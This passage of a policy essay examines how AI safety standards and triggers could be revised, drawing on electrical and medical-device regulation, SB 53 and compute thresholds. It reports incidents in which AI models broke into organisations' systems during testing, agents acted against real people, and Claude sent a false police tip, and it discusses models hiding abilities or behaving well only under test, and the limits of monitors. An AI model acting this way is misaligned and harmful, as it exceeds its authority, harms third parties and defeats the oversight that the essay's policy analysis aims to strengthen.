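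A law could also use a measured trigger, requiring the agency to review the threshold whenever efficiency has doubled since the last change. If efficiency tripled each year, reviews would come about every seven and a half months, and they would be less frequent if progress slowed. The law could limit any change to training runs that had not yet started.

### New kinds of product in the electrical code

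Electrical committees sometimes act when a new kind of product appears, though they don't wait for a test score before writing a rule. The 1984 edition of the National Electrical Code added an article on solar power systems when very few American homes had solar panels. Panels keep producing electricity in daylight even after someone switches off the grid supply, so engineers didn't need a series of accidents to see that the existing rules didn't fit.

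The first version didn't cover everything. Rapid shutdown of rooftop systems protects firefighters working near them, but the code didn't require a way to do it until 2014. Still, installers had basic rules long before solar panels became common, and the committee could improve those rules at scheduled revisions.

The committee had two advantages that AI standard-setters lack. Anyone can see that a solar panel is a new kind of product, whereas a model with a dangerous new ability may look just like the previous one. Solar panels also spread slowly enough for a three-year revision cycle to keep up, while a new model can reach millions of people within days.

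AI safety standards could require a review whenever developers introduce a new kind of system, such as agents that work for days without supervision. This would help with dangers that come from using models in a new way, which capability tests designed for the old way might miss.

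## The case for planning changes in advance and medical devices

If a new kind of AI system triggers a review, the committee may still have to revise the whole standard. The committee could work faster if the original drafters had identified the parts likely to go out of date and written them so that they could be replaced separately. The rest, a stable core, would change rarely and only by the full procedure.

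The main reason to plan changes in advance is that parts of a standard become outdated at different rates. A duty to test models before release could remain appropriate for decades, while a particular test may stop being informative within a year. The 2026 National Electrical Code took almost 32 months to write. If a committee chose a test with a useful life of one year at the start of such a process, the test would be out of date about 20 months before the standard was published.

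A stable core would also address much of the home builders' complaint. Companies could plan around duties that rarely change and expect updates only in the parts marked for them. Lobbyists couldn't use a routine update to a test as a chance to weaken a main duty.

### Planned adaptation in US regulation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for US examples of planned adaptation, in which the regulator has committed in advance to re-evaluate a rule from scratch and someone systematically gathers new evidence for that re-evaluation. Others call this planned adaptive regulation. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that applied it to autonomous cars and precision medicine, among other subjects.

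McCray and his colleagues found 32 federal initiatives for revisiting existing rules, but only five met both conditions. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any of those reviews had happened. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no study that had led to a change.

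The most developed of the five programmes covers air pollution. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six common pollutants every five years. EPA staff summarise the research, outside scientists check the summary, and officials decide whether to change the standard. Congress also funded extra research on airborne particles to inform the coming reviews. As the evidence improved, EPA moved from regulating all suspended particles to regulating those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5.

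The EPA often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after people sued. But it completed reviews for the six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

A planned review also gives researchers a reason to study a rule already in force. If nobody intends to reconsider the rule, few people will pay to find out whether it works. This weakens the argument for waiting until more evidence is available, because the evidence may not appear unless someone has scheduled a decision that will use it.

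All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. None began because an agency was keen on the idea. Officials worried that companies would resist a rule that might soon be relaxed, that changing course would look weak, and that they couldn't afford to re-examine old decisions. The worry about money was realistic. A scientific panel used to review the recommended daily allowances for nutrients about every five years, but it lost its core funding in 1995 and then had to find sponsors for each review. Regular updates to an AI standard would likewise need a budget as well as a schedule.

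### Sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a stated date unless someone renews it. The Publicly Available Specifications that ISO and IEC issue for urgent needs work this way.

An ISO committee can keep an old standard by confirming it, whereas a rule with a sunset clause expires if nobody acts, so its supporters must make the case for it again. Sunset clauses suit requirements that nobody expects to last, such as a particular method of monitoring an AI agent. They would be risky for a core duty, because opponents would only have to block the renewal.

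### Prescriptive and performance requirements

How soon a requirement goes out of date also depends on how drafters write it. A prescriptive requirement names the method to use. For example, ISO 11318, a standard recognised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets the dimensions of a connector for implantable defibrillators. A manufacturer can't use a better plug with different dimensions and still meet the standard.

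A performance requirement specifies the result to achieve. Fibresolve is AI software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from chest scans. It had to identify more than 30% of patients who had the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of those who did not, according to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026). The same requirement applied after the manufacturer considerably changed the software's design.

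*The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) quotes Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, which wants AI rules to regulate outcomes where possible because technology-specific rules "can quickly become outdated". But prescriptive requirements are much easier to check. An inspector can measure a connector in minutes, while testing Fibresolve took 300 patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

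### How FDA replaces an old edition

US device law requires manufacturers to show that their products are safe and effective, and leaves most technical detail to standards that private committees write. FDA decides which of these standards to recognise. A manufacturer can then meet part of the law's requirements by declaring that its device conforms to a recognised standard, or by providing other evidence.

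FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020) describes how this works:

1. Anyone with an interest can ask FDA to recognise a standard, and FDA must decide within 60 days.
2. FDA can recognise all of the standard, part of it or none. If it recognises only part, it lists the clauses it leaves out and gives its reasons.
3. When a new edition appears, FDA reviews the changes and decides whether to recognise it. If it does, it usually withdraws recognition from the old one.
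4. FDA may set a transition period in which it accepts either edition. It weighs the effect of delay on public health against the difficulty of making the change, and it can skip the transition in an emergency.
5. After the transition, FDA no longer accepts declarations based on the old edition in new applications. Devices it has already authorised keep their status.

Partial recognition lets the FDA use a good standard without accepting a bad clause in it. States can do the same with the electrical code by deleting sections, but the FDA makes one decision for the whole country. The transition period gives manufacturers time to adjust without letting them rely on the old edition indefinitely.

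Because the new edition does not apply retroactively, older devices can stay on sale for years. This would matter less for most AI models, which developers replace within months.

### IEC 60601-1 and its amendments

IEC 60601-1 is the general safety standard for electrical medical equipment. The IEC published its third edition in 2005 and amended it in 2012 and 2020. IEC (2020) lists a stability date of 2028, so the edition could last 23 years without a full replacement.

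The standard is also the core of a family of standards. Collateral standards add requirements for groups of equipment, such as devices used at home, and particular standards cover single types, such as external pacemakers. A committee can therefore update the rules for pacemakers without revising the rules for other equipment.

However, committees usually revise a collateral standard before the particular standards that refer to it, so a particular standard may cite an old version. FDA therefore lets manufacturers use the most recent version of the collateral standard that it has recognised.

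The 2020 amendment was slow to take effect in the United States:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | IEC publishes the amendment |
| March 2022 | AAMI, a US standards body for medical equipment, publishes the American version |
| August 2022 | FDA announces that it recognises the new version |
| December 2023 | FDA's transition period ends |

A Federal Register notice (2022) gives the recognition date, and UL's *Publication of National Versions of 60601-1 Standards* (2022) gives the other US dates. The whole process took about 40 months, and the American version appeared after 19. Replacing only part of a standard saves little time if several organisations then have to process the change one after another.

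Countries also set different deadlines. AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, asked the FDA to end its transition periods on the same dates as Europe and Canada where possible, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

ISO and IEC normally allow an edition only two amendments. The third edition has had both, so the next substantial change should require a new edition.

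### European law and the state of the art

The EU has a different problem with the same standard. A manufacturer that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. In July 2022 UL reported that the EU had not yet listed the amended versions of IEC 60601-1 and its related standards. But EU device law also requires manufacturers to take account of the state of the art, so they had to comply with the new versions anyway, or work out the differences and deal with any resulting risks. In 2024 *Effective dates*, an online guide to device standards, still described IEC 60601-1 as not officially harmonised with the device regulation.

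With a state-of-the-art clause, the legal duty can move forward even when officials are slow to update the list, but manufacturers lose the certainty that a list should give them. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the same phrase. The uncertainty is greater there because AI developers often have no agreed text that represents best practice, while a device maker can look up the newest edition of a standard.

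### The software standard IEC 62304

IEC 62304, the medical software standard published two decades after the Therac-25 overdoses, has been difficult to replace. The IEC amended it in 2015, but a proposed second edition, which would have covered health software more broadly, failed to win approval in 2021. The standard covers all of software development and maintenance, so a new edition can affect how every company in the field works, which gives many people a reason to object.

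For risk management, standards bodies instead kept ISO 14971, the general standard for medical devices, and AAMI wrote a separate guide in 2022 to applying it to machine learning. FDA recognised the guide, and the British standards body issued its own version in 2023, according to *AI in imaging*. Standards bodies can publish a guide like this without reopening the main standard, but the guide can't remove a requirement that has become wrong, so the main standard still needs an occasional full review.

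### Predetermined change control plans

Recognition lets FDA keep up with changes in standards. In December 2022, Congress added predetermined change control plans to deal with changes in the devices themselves. A manufacturer normally needs FDA's agreement before it significantly changes an authorised device, which is awkward for AI software that developers may want to retrain often. With a plan, the manufacturer describes future changes and FDA reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

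The law, 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, covers devices that FDA approves individually and devices it clears because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market (the predicate). Two of its conditions are particularly useful.

The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it later.

Also, only the version FDA originally reviewed can serve as a predicate, the device with which a new product is compared. Suppose each new product were 3 percentage points less accurate than its predicate. After four steps, the latest product would be 12 points less accurate than the first, although no single step looked serious. The rule prevents changes made under a plan from adding to this kind of drift.

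FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the current advice for AI software. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

- **Description of modifications:** the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- **Modification protocol:** how it will develop, test and introduce each change. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides this into managing data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and updating the device.
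- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

FDA must authorise the plan as part of a decision on the device before the manufacturer makes any change under it (RAPS, 2024). A change then needs no new submission if the plan describes it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for new intended uses, software that keeps learning by itself, or unrestricted replacement of the model. FDA's guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

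### How Fibresolve changed under its plan

Fibresolve's manufacturer, IMVARIA, used a plan of this kind to produce a second version. The original software analysed only the chest scan. Version 2 adds another model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on the original when that information is missing.

Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the same minimum results as version 1. It also had to be "non-inferior", which here meant that the company could rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points:

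lower confidence limit of (version 2 − version 1) > −10 points

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include IMVARIA staff, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

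Both lower limits are well above −10, so version 2 passed. The improvement was small, with a net gain of three correct diagnoses among the 83 patients with the disease and three fewer false alarms among the other 217. It could be due to chance, but the plan didn't require an improvement.

Much depends on the details of the protocol in this example. A 10-point margin is wide, so the fixed minimums are needed to stop a series of updates from gradually making the software worse. Using the same patients makes the two versions easy to compare, but if the company reused them for many later versions, it could end up choosing software that happened to suit those 300 people. Both versions also found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still good, a weakness that can't be seen in the averages.

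### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek and colleagues found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). This may be partly because manufacturers had no final guidance for most of that period. FDA proposed the idea in 2019 but did not finish its guidance until December 2024. Lawyers also warned that the plans take considerable effort to write (Eglovitch, 2025, *Experts offer advice on preparing PCCPs*).

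Change control plans are becoming more common in radiology, which accounts for most AI devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, of which FDA cleared 22 in 2025. It also counted 170 devices with plans across all medical fields, but that figure seems to include devices without AI.

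The public summaries of the radiology plans did not mention continuous monitoring, or any drop in performance that would require the manufacturer to retrain the software. The confidential plans may contain such triggers, but outsiders can't check. Without triggers, a plan allows a manufacturer to improve its device but doesn't require it to. A similar plan for an AI safety standard would make revision easier, but someone would still need a reason to start revising.

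### Requirements that nobody can test yet

Fibresolve's performance requirement works because doctors have an accepted way to find the right answer. Surgical tissue was available for 94.7% of the patients in the study. Much of frontier AI safety has no equivalent. A standard could require that a model never deceive its overseers, but no accepted test can show this, and a model that recognises the test may behave well only during it. Even in medicine, *AI in imaging* notes that developers don't always know how to show that they follow the agreed principles for machine learning. If nobody can verify that a model meets a performance requirement, each company in effect judges its own compliance.

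One solution is to put the test methods in an annex with a shorter revision cycle. The core would state the required result, and the annex would specify how to measure it. Device standards already do something similar, since many entries on FDA's list contain only a test method. For example, one describes how to use dye to find leaks in sterile packaging. FDA lists both the 2015 and 2023 editions of that test, while the need for sealed packaging has stayed the same.

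An annex helps when a good test exists but goes out of date quickly. It helps much less when nobody knows how to measure the result, because more frequent committee meetings won't by themselves produce a valid test.

It also gives whoever controls the annex some control over the core. Suppose a standard requires models to refuse 99% of requests for help with building a weapon. If the committee replaces a difficult set of requests with an easier one, a model that used to refuse 95% might pass, although the core hasn't changed. To guard against this, the committee should run the old and new tests on the same models before it switches. Similarly, US electrocution figures for 2002 exist under both the old and new counting methods, so readers can see that the sudden drop came from the change in method.

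Where no valid test exists, a temporary prescriptive requirement is probably better than a performance requirement that nobody can check. An inspector can confirm that a test environment has no internet access, or that a monitor stops any run that breaks the rules. Such measures may become obsolete or prove insufficient, so they belong in the annex with a sunset clause. The committee would then have to decide regularly whether they were still the best option.

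### AI rules with replaceable parts

The EU's AI Act already has some of this structure. Its main text sets duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 51 lets the European Commission change the compute threshold that helps identify them. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This is much quicker than amending the Act.

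The threshold is still 10²⁵ operations, which suggests that the Commission has not used its power to change it. At the rate of progress in Anthropic's example, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations when the Act came into force in August 2024 would have taken about a ninth as many two years later. The power to change the threshold quickly is of limited use until the Commission agrees on what the threshold is for. If the aim is to catch every model with a given capability, this progress is a reason to lower it, but the Commission might need to raise it as developers use more compute if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models.

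The Act also has a counterpart to the FDA's change plans. A provider of a high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of these changes must be. If regulators accept vague descriptions, the exemption could cover changes that nobody has really assessed.

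California's SB 53 separates the parts differently, putting the duties in the statute and the technical detail in each developer's safety framework. But these frameworks lack the separation of roles that McCray and his colleagues found in all five programmes they studied. A developer usually gathers most of the evidence, decides whether to change its framework and writes the new version. FDA, by contrast, reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it.

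An AI developer could submit a similar plan to an outside body, listing the safeguards and tests it might replace and how well each replacement would have to perform compared with the original. This would work better for safeguards than for models, because frontier developers regularly replace the whole model, which goes beyond what FDA allows in such plans. US device law also requires the product to be safe before any planned change, and AI developers should have to meet the same condition. Otherwise a developer could release a model with weak safeguards and rely on a promise to strengthen them later.

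## Whether incidents and capability gains are noticed in time

A plan for change can shorten a revision, but someone first has to notice that a revision is needed. Triggers can fail in three ways: people may miss the event, raise an alarm about something harmless, or notice a real event too late. Reducing one kind of failure often increases another. For example, a company that investigates every odd log entry will miss fewer incidents but have more false alarms.

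| | Incident reports | Capability tests | Compute thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed events | Nobody detects or reports the event, or it falls outside the legal definition | The test doesn't bring out the ability, or is too easy to measure it | Efficient training keeps a capable model below the number |
| False alarms | The event turns out to be harmless | A developer can't rule out an ability that the model lacks | A large but inefficient model exceeds the number |
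| Delay | The time until someone finds and reports the event | The time until the next assessment | Very short for a model above the number, but the number itself can stay out of date for years |

### Device problems that never reached the regulator

Medical devices have a long history of incident reporting, and auditors have measured how many problems go unreported. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, published *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting*. It found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached FDA. The more serious a problem was, the less likely anyone was to report it. Hospitals had no federal duty to report problems until Congress imposed one in 1990.

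Under-reporting on this scale would make a trigger very slow. Suppose that a committee must review a standard after k reports of the same fault, and that people report each occurrence with probability p. The average number of occurrences before the review is then

k / p

A committee that waits for three reports of a fault before acting will act after about 300 occurrences if people report 1% of them, and after about six if they report half.

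Reporting duties have since produced far more reports, but many arrive late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022, comparing the date when the manufacturer learned of each event with the date when FDA received the report. Manufacturers normally have 30 days, and they met that deadline for 71% of the reports. Another 4.5% arrived late but within 180 days, and 9.1% arrived after that. The rest had missing or invalid dates. The study could not count events that nobody reported, so it gives little evidence of how many events FDA still misses.

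The FDA also has to pick out the important reports. Almost two thirds of all reports concerned malfunctions, and only 0.3% concerned deaths. A report doesn't prove that the device was at fault. The raw number of reports is a poor trigger for revising a standard because it rises when people report more diligently as well as when devices get worse.

### AI incidents found months later

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about this until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide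 tip"* (2026) dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. The spam filter had kept it from investigators, which limited the harm but also made it less likely that anyone outside Anthropic would notice. Even if SB 53 had covered the event, its reporting deadline would not have helped, because the clock starts only when an incident is discovered.

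The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July also went unnoticed for some time. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, dates them to between April and July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the break-ins, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). Anthropic had the records of its test runs all along, but it might have searched them much later if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

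The Hugging Face break-in shows that an event can be widely known and still not set off a trigger. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to California, the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Better monitoring would not have changed that, because the problem was the legal definition.

Monitoring can catch more incidents, but rare events make false alarms hard to avoid. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Suppose that a monitor had flagged all three and wrongly flagged one harmless run in every thousand. It would have raised about 141 false alarms, and the share of alarms that were real would have been

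3 / (3 + 141) ≈ 2%

People can check 144 alarms, but the same monitor would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day if it ran on 100 million daily conversations. A duty to review a standard should therefore depend on confirmed incidents instead of raw alarms, even though confirming incidents takes time.

### The ageing of the 10²⁶ threshold

A compute threshold doesn't depend on anyone reporting an accident, but it becomes a less accurate proxy for capability as training methods improve.

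SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer.

Whether the law misses those models depends on which training the law and Anthropic's figure each count. After a model's main training on text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that cites a clarification on Twitter, Anthropic's figure also includes later training. If that second-hand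 account is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under SB 53.

Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 if it has trained even one model above the threshold. A reply to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it. However, some of the law's duties depend on the individual model. A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, and losing control of such a model isn't a critical safety incident under the law, even if someone dies.

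The yearly recommendations that SB 53 requires should keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that the current number no longer keeps the definition focused on those models.

When SB 53 passed, the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of the opposite problem, that better computing technology and continued investment could push more and more models over the threshold. Both problems can happen at once. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* predicted that a fixed threshold would miss efficient new models while still flagging older, inefficient ones.

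The size of the drift depends on how fast training methods improve. If efficiency doubles every d months, the compute needed after t months for a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations is

10²⁶ × 2^(−t/d)

The 10²⁶ figure was already in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, about 37 months before Kaplan's disclosure. Reason Foundation puts the doubling time for efficiency at 16 months. At that rate, the equivalent threshold would now be about 2 × 10²⁵. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, the threshold would be about 3 × 10²⁴.

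Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes new rules with a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which would apply only if the company earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The size test would prevent many false alarms about small companies. But lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ offsets 4.4 years of progress at Reason Foundation's rate, and only 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually. In the second case, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would already fall below the new threshold.

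Developers could also use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training. More efficient training methods lower loss without using more compute, so loss would reflect some of the progress that a compute threshold misses. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response, but he also sees drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would miss abilities models gain at that stage. Developers also rarely share these figures, which makes loss harder for outsiders to check.

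### Capability tests that stop giving a warning

Testing a capability directly avoids the drift in compute thresholds, but a test can quickly become too easy. The UK AI Security Institute measures whether models can break into simulated computer networks. A model first took over the Institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026. On 1 December the Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken it over.

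The test was easier in some ways because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access. Still, a test that one model always fails and the next always passes gives little warning before the dangerous ability appears. Testers can get more warning by recording how far each model gets and by including networks of intermediate difficulty.

Once models pass a test easily, it also can no longer rule out stronger abilities. Developers used to cite poor scores as evidence that a model was below a dangerous threshold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) explains that this was becoming difficult in early 2026, as models reached the top of METR's suite of long tasks.

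In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A reassuring result is worth much less if the method would often give the same result for a dangerous model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the method always recognises a low risk. If it misses a high risk 5% of the time, a reassuring result reduces the chance of high risk to about 0.6%. If it misses 60% of the time, the chance falls only to about 6%. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also weaken as models become more capable, even if nobody changes the safeguards.

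Outsiders may not be able to tell when a developer has missed a threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February report, notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR got answers to more than two dozen questions, but most outsiders don't have that access.

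### A calendar as a backstop

A scheduled review gives people another chance to find what a trigger missed. Suppose that reviews happen every T months, that each one has a probability d of finding the problem, and that the problem is equally likely to start at any point between reviews. The average delay before a review finds it is

T × (1/d − 1/2)

If yearly reviews always find a problem, they find it six months after it arises, on average. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding it, the average delay rises to 18 months. Quarterly reviews with the same success rate would reduce that delay to four and a half months.

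Frequent reviews don't help much if they rely on the same evidence that triggers a revision. A company that reads only its list of reported incidents will miss the unreported ones every time. A useful review would search a sample of old logs, ask outside testers what they found, and check whether new models still fit the legal definitions. Anthropic could have found its earliest break-ins sooner by searching its existing test records every quarter.

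A review can also miss problems that fall outside its scope. California's yearly review should examine the compute threshold, but the law doesn't require the department to reconsider the definition of a critical safety incident, which didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in.

Incidents prompted the state to examine that question anyway. In September the governor issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which mentions apparent attempts to use AI to make bioweapons and AI agents that worked to defeat security measures. The resulting report recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory safety standards and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The report came out on 18 November, about six weeks before the scheduled recommendations were due.

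A review schedule can't prevent harm that happens entirely between two reviews. If a developer releases a model's weights and discovers a dangerous ability six months later, it can revise its tests but can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Reviewers also can't recover evidence that nobody kept, so a standard that relies on reviews needs to specify how long developers must keep their logs.

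### Testing a trigger against past events

Standard-setters can test a trigger by applying its exact wording to past events. The table does this roughly for four groups of events from 2026, using SB 53's definition and the broader definition of "control incident" in the federal agencies' October practices.

| Event | Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face's systems | No, according to the state | Yes |
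| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Probably not, since nobody was hurt | Arguable, since Claude treated the systems as part of the exercise |
| Agents act against real people or organisations in UK tests | Probably not, since nobody was hurt | Yes |
| Claude sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | No | Arguable, since its task was to try things out on web pages |

The federal definition does better, but its drafters wrote it after the July incidents became public. A fairer test would use events they had not seen, such as later incidents or cases from other companies. It should also include harmless events, because a definition that covered everything would catch every incident but cause many false alarms.

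Four groups of events are far too few to show that a trigger is reliable. If a trigger catches all n events in a representative sample, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Even if the trigger caught all four events, it could still miss up to 53% of cases (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). It would have to catch about 60 out of 60 to lower that limit to 5%.

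Real incidents on that scale would be a good test of detection but would do great harm, so developers can create harmless ones instead. An outside team could plant records of fake incidents in a company's logs and measure how many its staff find, and how quickly. The team would have to make the fake incidents as varied and as hard to spot as real ones, or the test would overstate how well the staff detect real incidents.

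Two independent searches of the same logs can also show how many incidents remain undiscovered. If the first search finds a incidents, the second finds b, and c appear in both, the estimated total is

a × b / c

For example, if the company finds 20 incidents, outside reviewers find 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together the searches found 25, so about five are still missing. The true number would be higher if both teams tended to miss the same kinds of incident.

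To check a capability trigger, a developer could run its current warning tests on a series of older models whose abilities are well known. The tests should raise an alarm early enough in the series that the developer would have had time to put safeguards in place before any model reached the dangerous level. The developer could also train a model to hide a known ability and see whether testers who haven't been told about the ability can find it.

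Compute thresholds are the easiest to check. A regulator can list the most capable models of the past year, ask developers how much compute they used for training, and count how many models exceeded the threshold. The regulator should then publish which of these models fell below the threshold and which models it covered unnecessarily, so that others can judge whether a lower threshold would work better.

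## How long a revision takes to change practice

After a problem is noticed, someone has to rewrite the standard, and governments or companies have to adopt the new text. For most formal standards, these two stages take longer than the wait for the next edition, so a shorter revision cycle helps less than people might expect.

Suppose that findings which call for a change arrive evenly through a cycle of T months. On average, each one waits T/2 for the next cut-off for proposals. If drafting then takes P months and adoption takes A, the average delay is

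T/2 + P + A

With a trigger, the wait for the cut-off disappears, but someone has to detect the event first. If that takes D months, the delay is

D + P + A

If a committee revises a standard every three years, and each revision takes two years to draft and two to adopt, the average delay is 66 months: 18 waiting for the next revision to begin, 24 for drafting and 24 for adoption. With a one-year cycle, the average wait falls to 6 months and the total to 54, so the committee would publish three times as many editions to shorten the delay by 12 months.

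Even that saving is optimistic. If drafting takes 24 months and proposals close every 12, people have to propose changes to an edition that the committee won't finish for another year. To finish each edition before closing proposals for the next, the committee would need a cycle of at least 24 months, which would save only six months.

A shorter cycle does more for proposals that fail the first time. If a sound proposal has a probability s of success in each cycle, the average delay becomes

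T × (1/s − 1/2) + P + A

When s is one half, a change takes 102 months to reach practice under the three-year cycle and 66 under the yearly cycle, so the saving grows from 12 months to 36. But if a panel rejected the proposal for lack of evidence, resubmitting it a year later helps only if someone has gathered the evidence in the meantime.

### How long states take to adopt the electrical code

The 2026 edition of the National Electrical Code took effect 24 months after proposals for it closed, so P in the formula was 24. The 2029 edition is due 29 months after its closing date for proposals. Those five extra months would cancel almost half of the time a yearly cycle could save.

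Adoption takes even longer. The *NEC® Adoption List*, maintained by a training company for electricians, shows which edition each state enforces. In December 2026 it lists ten states on the 2026 edition (including Washington, where adoption doesn't start until 31 December), 18 on the 2023 edition and 14 on the 2020 edition. Tennessee uses the 2017 edition, and Indiana still uses the 2008 edition for commercial buildings. The other six states leave the choice to local governments.

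Massachusetts was the first state to enforce the 2026 edition of the National Electrical Code, in April 2026, about seven months after it took effect nationally. The typical state takes much longer. The 2023 edition took effect on 1 September 2022, according to Citel's *Where is the National Electrical Code in effect as of 2025*. By 1 October 2025, 20 states had finished updating to it, according to an NFPA count quoted in EC&M's *Unpacking Key Revisions to the 2026 NEC*. Vermont and Rhode Island followed by 1 December, bringing the total to 22, half of the 44 states with a statewide code. The median lag was therefore about 39 months.

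New Jersey and Wisconsin moved to the 2023 edition in August and September 2026, a year after the 2026 edition replaced it. A state that takes more than three years to adopt one edition would skip most editions if a new one came out every year.

Many states already skip editions. *Falling Behind on Electrical Safety* (NFPA, 2018) reports that nearly a third of the states with a statewide electrical code missed at least one update over three cycles. Millán (2018) summarises the findings in *Uneven Electrical Code Adoption Opens Up Fire and Personal Injury Risk*. Massachusetts adopted new editions fastest and Pennsylvania slowest. Pennsylvania took over 60 months to bring the 2008 edition into effect and had adopted nothing newer by 2018. It reached the 2020 edition only in January 2026, when NFPA had already issued two later ones.

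The study found that states that adopt all their building codes as a package tend to take at least ten months longer. States with a dedicated electrical board adopt a new edition in about half the time of states without one and are half as likely to skip an edition, according to FMLink's *How quickly does your state adopt the latest National Electrical Code* (2018). These are only correlations, and a state that sets up an electrical board may already care more about electrical safety. NFPA publishes the code, so it has an interest in prompt adoption.

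Still, judging by the figures, there seem to be easier ways to save time than a yearly cycle. A state that stopped waiting for its other codes might save 10 months, nearly as many as the 12 a yearly cycle would save, without anyone having to write an extra edition.

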